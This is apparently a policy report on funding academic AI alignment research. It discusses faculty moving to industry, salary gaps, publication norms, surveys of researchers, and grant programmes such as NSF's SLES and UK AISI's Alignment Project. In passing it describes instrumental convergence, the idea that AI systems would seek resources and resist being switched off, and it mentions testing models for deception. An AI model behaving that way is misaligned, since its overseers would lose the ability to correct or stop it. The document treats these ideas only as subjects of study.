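Survey data show fewer professors leaving for non-academic jobs than these stories suggest. CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* records 267 departures from computing departments in 2025. Of those who left, 105 retired, 101 moved to other universities, and only 20 took non-academic jobs. Those 20 were about half of one percent of the departments' roughly 3,600 tenured and tenure-track professors. Even if AI specialists were only a quarter of the faculty and all 20 were AI specialists, about 2% of AI specialists would have left for non-academic jobs that year.

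That figure is probably too low for 2026, because the survey came before this year's moves and a professor who joins a company while on leave may not count as a departure. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that he expects most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, by Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry, and that their later research tended to be less novel and have less impact.

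However, industry hiring affects every branch of AI. It can explain why universities do less AI research than they might, but it explains a shortage of alignment research in particular only if alignment researchers leave for industry at a higher rate than other AI researchers. This is plausible, because *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found that researchers who used deep learning were much more likely to move to industry, and most experimental alignment work uses deep learning. Miserocchi and colleagues' data could settle the question if someone marked which authors had written alignment papers.

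A professor's departure can also help alignment while reducing the amount of alignment research done at universities. Tsimerman was a pure mathematician, so his move probably increases the total amount of safety research.

### What a grant would have to match

The pay gap between industry and universities is largest among the top earners. Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study that linked the publications of 42,000 American AI researchers to census records of their earnings. In 2015 dollars, pay for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million, while pay for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* mentions a recent reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher.

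Closing the annual $1.55 million gap for five years would cost $7.7 million per professor, about as much as thirteen of the Alignment Project's grants. Public funders are unlikely to do that, and the expense would be hard to justify.

The typical gap is much smaller. Researchers who moved permanently from universities to companies earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia. CRA's *Faculty Salaries* puts the median nine-month salary for an assistant professor in 2025 at about $131,000, or $160,000 with two months of summer pay from the NSF. A 63% rise on $160,000 is about $100,000 a year. A government could afford to pay this extra amount to a few dozen people, but an ordinary NSF grant can't be used for it because the agency pays at the academic rate. The estimate is rough, since much of the earnings data comes from before the boom in generative AI.

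A salary supplement may not be enough to keep researchers in universities, because it would not give them the research resources that companies offer. According to 爱范儿, Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, said she needed the data, compute and budget for safety research on the most advanced models. Gonzalez likewise told The Information that it would be very hard to give up a company's research resources and return to working with poorly equipped graduate students.

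### Publication and promotion

Some people in alignment think academic publishing discourages work on the subject. In the 2023 online discussion *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, one commenter, who admits to having little data, argues that a serious AI conference will usually accept a paper only if it demonstrates that something works or uses theory to explain something already known. In the commenter's view, research on how to align a system that doesn't exist yet does neither, so a student would struggle to publish enough of it for a dissertation and her supervisor would steer her towards something else.

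*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, provides some indirect evidence for this. It examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences. Nearly all emphasised performance, only 15% explained how the work connected to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms. But these papers had already succeeded and were mostly on other subjects, so they don't show how reviewers treat speculative alignment papers. The two conferences have also changed. One of them, ICML, introduced a track in 2024 for position papers, which argue for a view and need no new experiments.

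In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) studied about 9,000 AI papers that came with code. Teams of academics and company researchers chose questions closer to industry's, and their papers and code were more successful than those of purely academic teams. This gives academics who want recognition some reason to work on topics that interest companies. Those topics include parts of alignment, so the effect could be either more or less academic alignment research.

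ICLR's public archive allows a better test because it includes rejected papers with their reviews. A researcher could sort the alignment submissions into experimental and conceptual papers. If reviewers mark down the conceptual papers mainly for lacking experiments, the commenter is right about at least one important conference. If conceptual papers do as well as the others, or hardly anyone submits them, something else is the obstacle.

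Evidence on tenure committees is even thinner. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026), a former department chair, writes that computer scientists too often count a colleague's papers, and that young researchers respond by publishing the smallest results a conference will accept. When he asked job candidates to submit a single paper, he wasn't sure that his colleagues always read it. This is one person's experience, though he ran such committees.

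Fortnow was commenting on a statement by a group of theoretical computer scientists who worry that AI has made papers easy to produce. They want hiring departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones, and to test more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them. The change could also help alignment research, because someone who spends two years on one hard problem would be at less of a disadvantage against a colleague who publishes every few months.

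Judging researchers on three papers wouldn't remove the pivot penalty. Assuming each paper's chance is independent, the rates Hill and colleagues found give a researcher who writes ten papers a 54% chance of at least one hit if they all stay close to her previous work, and a 20% chance if they all move far from it. A committee that judged the three papers by their citations would still prefer the researcher who stayed close to her earlier work, though a committee that read them might not.

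### What AI researchers think of safety research

The largest survey to ask AI researchers about alignment is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they invited researchers from universities and companies who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15%. Of the respondents asked about safety research, 70% thought society should prioritize it more than it did, up from about half in a smaller survey in 2016.

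The survey also included a description of the alignment problem. Some 54% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

The survey had a 15% response rate, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. If they were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share who want more safety research would be 54% instead of 70%, still a majority. The share who consider alignment very important would fall from 54% to 37%.

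These answers fit a field in which many people approve of alignment research but few do it. A professor who thinks a problem is important, hard and no more urgent than her own has no strong reason to switch. The belief that alignment research can wait therefore seems to explain why so few do it better than hostility to the subject does. That belief may have weakened since 2023, because AI systems have become far more capable.

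Some academics may not know the arguments about AI risk. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* More than three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only about a fifth had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The sample was small and self-selected, so the exact percentages aren't reliable, but it is striking that so few knew one of the basic arguments in alignment.

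Opinions can shift quickly in a single department. The PhD student who started the 2023 discussion reported that one faculty member at the University of Amsterdam was planning a course that would cover scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check), and that four others had begun reading about existential safety.

### Philanthropy as a test

If the terms of public grants are the main obstacle, universities should do more alignment research when someone offers them better terms. The foundation Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, offered better terms at Berkeley. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and in 2021 it gave about $11 million, also over five years. The two grants average about $1.7 million a year, compared with $100,000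 a year for the median American project grant, though the centre supports several professors and their students.

Research and academic posts followed the foundation's funding. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the centre's early students, now leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. Others left academia. Rohin Shah went to DeepMind, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. Dragan was one of the centre's professors. The foundation's money paid for training and time, but companies and non-profits still hired some of the people it had helped to train.

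The money's effect on what people studied is harder to judge. Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Dragan and Pieter Abbeel published one of the group's best-known papers, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in June 2016, about two months before the centre opened. The paper models a machine that has to learn what its user wants. Open Philanthropy was therefore funding people who had already started this work, which is a selection effect, although they could hardly have trained as many students without the grants.

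Most philanthropic grants for safety have been smaller. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant up to 2023 was about $265,000, close to an ordinary American project grant. Many of its larger grants went to non-profit groups such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy was free to support universities but often chose not to, perhaps because it found few willing professors, or because a non-profit could hire full-time staff and start sooner. The grant records don't show why, since foundations don't usually publish rejected applications.

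Private money can also disappear suddenly. Between February and August 2022 the FTX Future Fund committed about $32 million to AI safety, including $1.5 million for alignment theory under Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell. The fund closed that November when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt.

### Specialist funders and public panels

Some people in alignment would rather leave the subject to private funders. They argue that the politicians who control public money don't understand alignment and must rely on recognised experts. In a young field, those experts may have made their names in something else, and they will choose work that looks familiar to them. The private funders took an interest in alignment before it was fashionable, so they presumably understand it well enough to tell useful work from the rest.

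Critics reply that governments have long paid for specialised research that no minister understands. They also doubt that private funders look closely at technical details, and suspect that many decisions depend on superficial signs of quality, such as who the applicant is. A university gives people years to follow their own judgement, and it gives doctoral students an experienced supervisor, whom a newcomer with a small private grant may lack.

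The disagreement is about whether specialists can predict which alignment projects will succeed. Noticing early that a problem matters is a different skill from judging a proposed solution, and a handful of funders who know one another could all make the same mistake. A foundation and a public agency could test their reviewers' predictions cheaply by having both groups score the same 100 proposals and comparing the scores with the results five years later. The two options also overlap, since a government can employ specialists and a foundation can fund a professor.

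One suggestion from the 2023 discussion is that academics try conventional funders first and philanthropists keep their money for projects those funders won't support. This makes sense if public panels are cautious, but it would leave professors with the most unusual ideas dependent on very few donors.

### What a funder can influence

A public funder can't outbid AI companies for leading researchers, but it has more influence over people at the start of their careers. CRA's figures show that 38% of newly hired assistant professors came from postdoctoral jobs, where the median salary was about $66,500. Doubling the pay of 100 alignment postdocs would cost about $6.7 million a year, less than a fifth of the cost of sixty Alignment Project grants. The doubled salary still wouldn't match a company's offer, but postdocs would give up much less pay by staying in academia.

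Those postdocs would then need permanent jobs. Inside Higher Ed reported some years ago that universities generally succeeded when they tried to hire AI faculty, and that the real shortage was of posts. Hiring looks harder now. In 2025 departments filled 78% of the assistant professorships they advertised, and rejected offers were the most common reason jobs went unfilled. Posts are also scarce. The number of professors fell at every rank that year, and Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) reports that rich universities are hiring while many others have cut back or stopped. A funder could pay a new alignment professor's salary for five years, about $655,000 before benefits and overheads, if the university agreed to keep her afterwards. Under a project grant, the university has to find that money itself.

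Funders also have some power over career rewards. They can't make a department grant tenure for alignment research, but they can stop rewarding long publication lists in their own competitions. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, notes that the main German and Dutch research agencies already judge applicants on a few publications the applicants choose, and that Britain's national evaluation of universities works on a similar principle. She has seen the practice spread unevenly to hiring. Every committee she has served on asked for three papers, but only one or two of the jobs she applied for did.

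Beliefs are the hardest of these obstacles to change with money. A funder can pay for courses and workshops, which should help people who have never heard the arguments for alignment research. But a professor who knows those arguments and still thinks it is too early to work on the problem may respond to a grant offer by only relabeling her existing research.

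## Records of public grant programmes for AI safety and alignment

Professors can relabel existing research to win a grant only if the funder's rules allow it. Two public funders with very different rules have run sizeable competitions for AI safety and alignment research. The NSF asked for rigorous evidence that a whole system is safe, while Britain's AISI asked for ideas on alignment from almost any discipline.

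### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023 the NSF opened a targeted call named Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES). A learning-enabled system is one that uses machine learning, such as a car that recognises pedestrians with a neural network. The NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy gave the NSF $5 million for the programme.

NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered grants of up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5 million over four. Both are generous compared with the median American project grant of $300,000 over three years. The NSF expected to make about nine awards a year.

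Alignment research was eligible in principle. The call's list of unwanted behaviours includes "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to a definition of misalignment. The call also mentions inspecting a model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary testing would miss, and it covers general-purpose models as well as robots.

The NSF required every applicant to define safety precisely for the system as a whole, list the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how the team would check it. It returned proposals unread if they lacked any of the four required sections on these points. Teams asking for the larger grant also had to plan experiments on an actual system.

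It is much harder to show that a whole system is safe, which the NSF called "end-to-end" safety, than to show that one part is. If a robot's vision has a 99.99% chance of being right in any given second, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets through an hour without an error is 0.9999^3600, or about 70%. Improving the vision would help, but the team would also have to show that the robot's planning and steering can handle the remaining errors.

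Control engineers can specify that a drone must never touch the ceiling, assume a maximum wind speed, and then prove or test that the drone stays clear. Alignment researchers rarely have such a specification, and a language model's operating conditions include anything a user might type.

The NSF accepted experimental evidence in place of proof, which made its requirement easier to meet. For example, if a model shows no deception in 3,000 randomly sampled conversations, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that the rate of deception is below about one in 1,000. This holds only for conversations like those sampled, and only if the test reliably detects deception.

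The NSF also ruled out research on securing systems against adversaries. Many robustness researchers study deliberate attacks, so this rule excluded some of the people who could have moved to alignment most easily.

### What the first 11 awards paid for

By December 2023 the NSF had chosen 11 projects to share $10.9 million, an average of about $990,000 each. The table groups them by subject, based on the short descriptions that the NSF published. The grouping is a judgement, and one or two projects could fit under a different subject.

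| Subject | Projects | What they study |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles, power grids and other autonomous systems | 7 | A supervisor that can override a robot, rare events in power systems, stress tests for self-driving cars, verification of autonomous systems, and three projects on safe learning and control |
| General learning methods | 2 | Recognising unfamiliar data, and safety guarantees for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) |
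| Generative AI | 2 | Theory of how to keep generative models to their intended behaviour, and checks on AI systems that generate sequences |

Only the last two projects, at Harvard and at UCLA with the University of Illinois, are clearly close to alignment. The Harvard team wants mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT won't stray from their intended behaviour, and the project's title mentions both the near and the long term. If both projects received the average amount, alignment got about $2 million, or 18% of the money.

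Most SLES investigators came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems (machines run by software), according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). This covers both years of the programme, so the second set of awards probably didn't change the mix much. The NSF mostly funded researchers who already worked on topics close to its call, and most of them came from fields far from alignment.

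One of the Penn projects shows how researchers fitted the call to their own methods. Nikolai Matni, who led it, said in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) that his team took "end-to-end" to mean the whole cycle of designing a robot, deploying it, and using what goes wrong to improve the next design, though some people would take it to mean a guarantee on the full system. A four-legged robot learns more about safety from slipping on a patch of oil than from hours of walking on flat ground, and the team wants a theory of which data are valuable in this way. Matni said that people were already doing versions of this informally, so the grant probably let his team study a familiar problem more systematically and gave it little reason to change subject.

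The research SLES funded can still be valuable, since safer power grids are worth paying for and a good method for recognising unfamiliar data might also help with language models. But a funder can put "safety" in the title of a call, offer large grants and still get little alignment research, as happened with SLES. The NSF keeps rejected proposals confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether alignment researchers were turned down or decided not to apply after reading the rules.

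Open Philanthropy had already tried choosing alignment researchers itself. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records $16.6 million in grants in April 2022, many of them to professors and several for interpretability. That is more than three times what Open Philanthropy gave the NSF, and all of it went to projects chosen for their relevance to alignment. The NSF, however, could reach hundreds of departments and researchers who would not have applied to a foundation interested in AI risk.

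### The 2025 workshop

In February 2025 about 80 people met at the University of Pennsylvania to discuss the results. The organisers had also invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language processing, because the award holders came from a narrow set of fields. Researchers from IBM and the software company Galois attended, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind did.

The participants could not agree on one definition of safety. Some meant that a system stays within certain limits, as with the drone and the ceiling. Others meant that it resists attack, or that its users can understand what it will do and why. By the last definition, a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason is unsafe.

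Their research agenda went well beyond the original call. One of the four working groups covered attacks on language models and AI agents, a subject the NSF had excluded two years earlier. The group also proposed work on models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, released the month before. A team that wrote a four-year plan in 2023 could not have included such models and would now need the NSF's approval to change the project's objectives.

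The workshop report argues that AI safety suits publicly funded academics because companies struggle to make money from it and so give it less priority. This is Arrow's argument, and it is hard to reconcile with Strauss and colleagues' count, in which companies devote a larger share of their papers to safety than universities do. The argument applies better to the theory and formal proofs that many workshop participants produce.

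NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (SLES) now lists the programme as archived. Workshop participants called for a research programme that would bring the different communities together, but their report did not provide funding for one. An SLES team whose three-year grant ends around now has to seek its next grant in general competitions, against proposals from every other area of computing.

### The Alignment Project

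AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. The White House had called for similar funding a week earlier, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 new backers had raised the total to £27 million.

AISI asked for work on two problems: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries to, and how to build systems that don't try. It did not ask applicants to guarantee the safety of a complete system, although two of its advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, particularly favour methods with provable guarantees, according to UK AISI.

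UK AISI's research agenda, *Our priority research areas*, arranges its questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. AISI advises readers to skip to their own field, so an economist can find a problem in familiar terms without first reading ten years of alignment papers. Some fields get far more detail than others, mainly because AISI's own researchers had worked on them. One outside reader, in *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, found the agenda surprisingly theoretical and broad, and thought £15 million was modest compared with private spending on AI safety.

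Applicants first sent an expression of interest. AISI received more than 800 and, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, allowed one week to sort them. It invited 101 applicants to the second stage, where each spent four weeks improving their proposal with a "research sponsor". AISI funded 60 of the 101, or 59%.

The two-stage process probably saved applicants a lot of work. Astronomers spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal, according to a survey that Carnehl and colleagues cite. At that rate, full proposals from all 800 applicants would have taken about 93,000 hours. If an expression of interest takes 15 hours (a guess), the two-stage process took about 24,000.

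UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes the sponsor as an expert in the field who can discuss ideas with the grant holder throughout the project. This makes it easier for newcomers to switch to alignment research. But each sponsor can support only a limited number of projects, so the number of good grants depends on how many alignment specialists the funder employs.

The 41 applicants rejected at the last stage had already received four weeks of expert advice on alignment, which complicates any later comparison with the 60 winners. If many of the 41 go on to work in the field, some will have done so because of the programme, and the comparison will understate the programme's effect.

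Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Amazon also provided £5 million in cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). If the £27 million includes those credits, the average cash grant was about £370,000 rather than £450,000. Shared equally, the credits come to about £83,000, or $110,000, per project. At $3.50 per GPU-hour, $110,000 would pay for retraining a 70-billion-parameter model 20 times ($84,000) but not for training four smaller models from scratch ($280,000). Purely theoretical projects need very little computing, so the others may have received more than an equal share.

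### Newcomers and people already in the field

The Alignment Project seems to have attracted more researchers from outside alignment than SLES did. Besides the economists and physicists already mentioned, its winners include John Duchi, a Stanford professor of statistics and electrical engineering. He will work with Ramesh Johari and Benjamin Van Roy to study what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Van Roy has a second project, a mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system.

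Some grantees were already working on AI safety. Open Philanthropy paid Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli and other professors to work on interpretability in 2022, and LawZero exists solely to build safe AI. Funding them may well produce good research, but it adds fewer people to the field than funding newcomers.

Universities and funders picked these examples for publicity, so they can't show what share of the 60 teams were newcomers. AISI has published the full list of winners, and checking each team's papers from before July 2025 for earlier alignment work would take a few days. It would be harder to judge how much of a newcomer's project is new to her, since a statistician may study preference data with much the same methods she used on other data.

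### Company money in a public call

Anthropic and Amazon backed the fund from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and enough for 12 average grants. The other backers include government bodies in Canada and Australia, research charities and venture investors, some of whom may invest in alignment start-ups.

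The original £15 million would have paid for about 33 grants of the average size, so the later contributions nearly doubled the number of winners.

Joint funding also partly solves Arrow's problem, because companies that wouldn't fund general theory on their own may each pay a share, especially if a government pays too. Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said that the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions. A professor paid this way should be freer than one under contract to a single company.

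A grant holder may still hesitate to publish results that embarrass a backer. If OpenAI did not contribute to a future round of the same size, the fund would lose about one grant in five, and its staff and applicants would know that. The risk is greatest for research that tests a particular company's models and smallest for general theory. OpenAI is unlikely to have shaped the original call, because the government announced the company's money on the same day as the winners.

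SLES had a written rule that barred employees of its outside funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. This prevented the funders' money from returning to their own staff. A fund with company backers also needs a public rule that stops backers from choosing or vetoing projects or seeing results before publication.

Advisers can also have conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and LawZero, which he founded, won a grant. AISI says that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The field has so few senior people that a funder would have trouble finding competent advisers if it excluded everyone with a connection to an applicant. Publishing who took part in each decision is more realistic.

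### Why there was no second round in 2026

When AISI announced the winners, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. It later updated its website to say that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026 but expected to run other academic grants.

AISI has given no reason, but the most likely one is that the people who ran the fund left. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from AISI's alignment team were joining with Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory, to start a non-profit called Sequent. It soon changed its name to Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, leads it, and its founders include Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the alignment team. Resolution says that the alignment team ran the Alignment Project and that more of the team's members were joining.

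Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving to return to California for family reasons and would continue to advise AISI. He praises the institute warmly and gives no sign of a quarrel over the grants. But a programme that gives every shortlisted applicant four weeks with an expert is hard to repeat when experts have left and those who remain have 60 existing projects to support.

Money could also be part of the reason. Nearly half the £27 million came from backers who contributed after the launch, and they may not have wanted to give again so soon. AISI may also have decided to wait for some results first. More than one of these explanations could be true, and without a statement from AISI or its backers, outsiders can't confidently say which mattered most.

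UK AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* lists a post in its alignment group to lead work on the risks of AI agents and how to reduce them. This suggests that AISI is rebuilding the group, perhaps with a more practical focus than the Alignment Project's theoretical agenda.

Much more private money has gone to the people who left. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, with another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is about £120 million, more than four times the funding for the whole Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the grant as the foundation's largest ever for AI safety.

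This doesn't replace the second round for a professor, because Resolution is an independent research organisation that will spend most of the money on its own staff and computing. It has a small budget for grants to others, and it doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of supervision. It concedes that recruiting experienced researchers may reduce opportunities for the younger ones they would otherwise have mentored.

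The episode also gives applicants reason to rely less on a funder's promises. A professor who was rejected in the first round and spent the spring improving her proposal had no equivalent programme to submit it to that summer. Another who was thinking of hiring a student because she expected a second grant to follow her first now has reason not to.

### Smaller programmes in Canada and Britain

Other public programmes have offered smaller and shorter grants.

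| Programme | Applications | Awards | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLES, first year | Not published | 11 | Up to $800,000 over three years or $1.5 million over four |
| Alignment Project | More than 800 | 60 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| CIFAR's alignment grants | Part of the Alignment Project | 4 | 165,000 Canadian dollars for one year, possibly two |
| UK systemic safety grants | More than 300 | 20 | Up to £200,000 for one year |

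CIFAR, a Canadian research institute funded by governments and donors, supported four Canadian projects as its part of the Alignment Project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One of them, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, deals with failures so rare that ordinary testing would never find them. Another will study how models learn by using simulated particle physics data, for which researchers know the true answer. Three of the four project leaders already held CIFAR chairs in AI, so the grants mostly went to established AI researchers.

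The Canadian grants are worth about £90,000 each for the first year. That could pay a postdoctoral researcher, but no professor could responsibly start a doctoral student on it alone. The one-year limit also creates the pressure for early success that Manso warns about in his model, because the extension will presumably depend on how the first year goes.

Britain's systemic safety grants were meant to protect society from the effects of AI, so alignment was never their main purpose. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects on subjects such as misinformation, medical AI, trade-union training and the privacy of wearable devices. About five study how AI agents behave or make decisions. One of these, by Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford, examines how an AI system should decide when neither option is better than the other.

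More than 150 outside reviewers cut the 300 applications to 82, from which a panel and then AISI chose the winners. Fewer than 7% of applicants won a grant, which was worth at most £200,000. AISI had always meant these as trial grants. It planned to invite bids for larger projects later, according to UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*. C2D3's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice to Cambridge researchers, also mentions larger awards in future rounds. A 12-month first grant makes sense only if those later rounds take place. AISI has also run a Challenge Fund with grants of £50,000 to £200,000, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website.

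The European Union has tended to fund networks of existing laboratories. One such network, ELSA, began in 2022 under the German cybersecurity centre CISPA and works on certified robustness, privacy and human oversight. These subjects are closer to the research funded by SLES than to that funded by the Alignment Project.

### Grant timetables and forecasts of AI progress

AISI moved quickly for a public funder, but not as quickly as it had planned. It expected to notify applicants by 19 November 2025 but announced the winners on 20 February 2026, though some applicants may have heard earlier. The process took almost seven months from launch, including the application period, while NSF applicants wait 6.5 months after submitting a proposal.

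The first results take longer. The median foundation-model project in Hao and colleagues' study lasted 123 days. At that pace, a professor who already had staff and started on the day of the announcement could have finished in late June 2026, 11 months after the call opened. A professor who first had to hire someone to start in September would finish in January 2027, almost 18 months after the call opened. Theoretical work could take much longer.

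Resolution's founders think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may arrive within a few years, and they plan around the next two or three. Counted from June 2026, that period ends between mid-2028 and mid-2029. A second round in the summer of 2026 would have produced its first results between mid-2027 and early 2028, in time to influence later work. If the next comparable call opens in the summer of 2027, its first results will come between mid-2028 and early 2029. On this forecast, a one-year delay removes most of the time in which the research could be useful.

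A doctoral student who started in autumn 2026 would graduate around 2031. If a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that powerful AI arrives before then, and that her later work will be useful only if it doesn't, that work must be worth at least twice as much in the case where it is useful as a result delivered in 2027 to justify the same spending. At an 80% chance, it must be worth at least five times as much. The student will also produce research before she graduates, so the ratios needed to justify funding her are somewhat lower.

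Such forecasts are uncertain, and Resolution's founders had an incentive to stress urgency because they were raising money for a large organisation. But their point about scattered grants is reasonable. If research groups exchange ideas every six months and only two or three years remain, they will do so only four to six times. The founders propose putting the researchers in one building and using AI systems for much of the research. A public fund could get part of the benefit by bringing its grant holders together more often, which costs far less than a new institute.

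Private funders can also speed up more easily. Coefficient Giving says it has shortened its investigations of possible grants and is making larger grants. A public agency has to be fair to every applicant and account for taxpayers' money, but not every delay comes from those duties. AISI's timetable allowed only six weeks for applications, in late summer, and three to five weeks for the final decision. If AISI kept to the earlier dates, the three-month delay came at the final stage, after it had read all the proposals. It could have started the projects that everyone agreed on and taken longer to decide on the rest.

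### What 800 applications show

A 2025 count found 620 full-time technical specialists in organisations devoted to AI safety, and more teams than that applied to the Alignment Project. The applicants came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so the total was not the result of a few large groups each sending many proposals. Funders need not worry about finding enough interested people, at least for grants of this size.

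The number of willing university researchers is harder to work out. Companies and charities could apply as well as universities, and AISI has not said how many of each did. An application may also name five people, some of whom may appear on other applications. SLES allowed each investigator only one proposal per deadline, so its total, if the NSF published it, would be a better count of people.

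An expression of interest is also a weak sign of commitment. The 101 shortlisted proposals are the safest minimum estimate of useful demand, because AISI judged them worth developing and their teams then spent four weeks on them with no guarantee of funding. At the average grant, funding the 41 shortlisted proposals that were turned down would have cost about £18 million more. Funding all 800 applicants would have cost £360 million, but many of them presumably had weak ideas or only a slight interest in alignment. Useful demand therefore lies somewhere between 101 and 800 proposals, and AISI could narrow the range by saying how many of the 700 rejected at the first stage it would have funded with more money.

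Applications also do not show who would stay in alignment research. All 60 winners came from eight countries, so applicants in at least 34 others have no grant and perhaps no colleague nearby who works on alignment. Some will have gone back to their previous subjects. AISI has the applicants' contact details and could send them a short survey a year after the decision, asking what they are working on, who is paying for it, and whether they still have the idea they sent in.

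## Records of research centres, ARPA-style programmes and independent laboratories

None of the public grants described so far could pay for ten years of work, a staff of engineers and several large training runs. Governments can fund research on that scale in at least three ways. They can pay for a centre that several universities share, give one manager broad control over a collection of projects, or pay for a laboratory that no university controls. The second approach is called the ARPA model, after a defence agency that the United States founded in 1958.

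| | NSF centre | ARPA-style programme | NSF X-Lab (independent laboratory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the topic | Researchers propose it | A programme manager | The NSF picks a field, and the team picks a goal within it |
| Who employs the researchers | Mostly their universities | Whichever university, company or charity wins the money | The laboratory, or an employer that it reimburses |
| How the funder judges progress | A competition for renewal | The manager checks milestones and can change or stop a project | The NSF pays for each milestone the team completes |
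| What happens when the money ends | The centre looks for other funders | The project needs a customer, an investor or another grant | The laboratory finds outside support, changes form or closes |

### What a centre can buy

In August 2026 NSF announced $90 million over five years for three new Science and Technology Centers, in fields including AI, biotechnology, fusion and robotics. Each centre will receive about $6 million a year and can compete for up to five more years of funding.

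An alignment centre could spend $6 million a year roughly as follows. The student cost and the GPU price match the earlier estimates for a single professor. The other staff costs include overheads and are guesses.

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| 25 doctoral students at $80,000 | $2.0 million |
| 10 postdoctoral researchers at $130,000 | $1.3 million |
| 6 research engineers at $250,000 | $1.5 million |
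| 340,000 H100-hours at $3.50 | $1.2 million |

That much compute would keep about 39 chips busy all year. It would be enough for 14 projects like the earlier one of retraining a 70-billion-parameter model 20 times, but not for training one model of that size from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 516,000 chip-hours. The engineers may matter more than the chips, because a professor with $100,000 a year can't hire even one engineer, and her students take their knowledge of the code with them when they graduate.

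The NSF's AI institutes are somewhat smaller. In 2023 the NSF and NIST, the government's standards institute, gave $20 million over five years to TRAILS, an institute for trustworthy AI that the University of Maryland leads with three other universities. That is $4 million a year, or $1 million per university if shared equally. TRAILS concentrates on law, governance and public involvement in AI design, which is safety research in the broad sense but mostly not alignment. The same was true of most of the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards.

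A renewed centre lasts long enough for two successive groups of doctoral students to finish. Some last longer. James Williams and Courtland Lewis surveyed the NSF's Engineering Research Centers in 2010 and found that most were still operating after NSF funding ended. But those centres work closely with companies from the start, so they have obvious sources of replacement funding. An alignment centre would probably have to turn to AI developers, and it might survive only by dropping general theory. Survival is therefore a poor measure of whether a centre has kept working on its original problem.

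### Managers who can pick and stop projects

ARPA-E, an American agency for energy research, gives its managers far more power than an NSF program officer normally has. They serve renewable three-year terms and don't have to follow reviewers' scores when they recommend projects, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). They can change a project's milestones, budget and timetable while it is running, and they must recommend ending projects that fall short.

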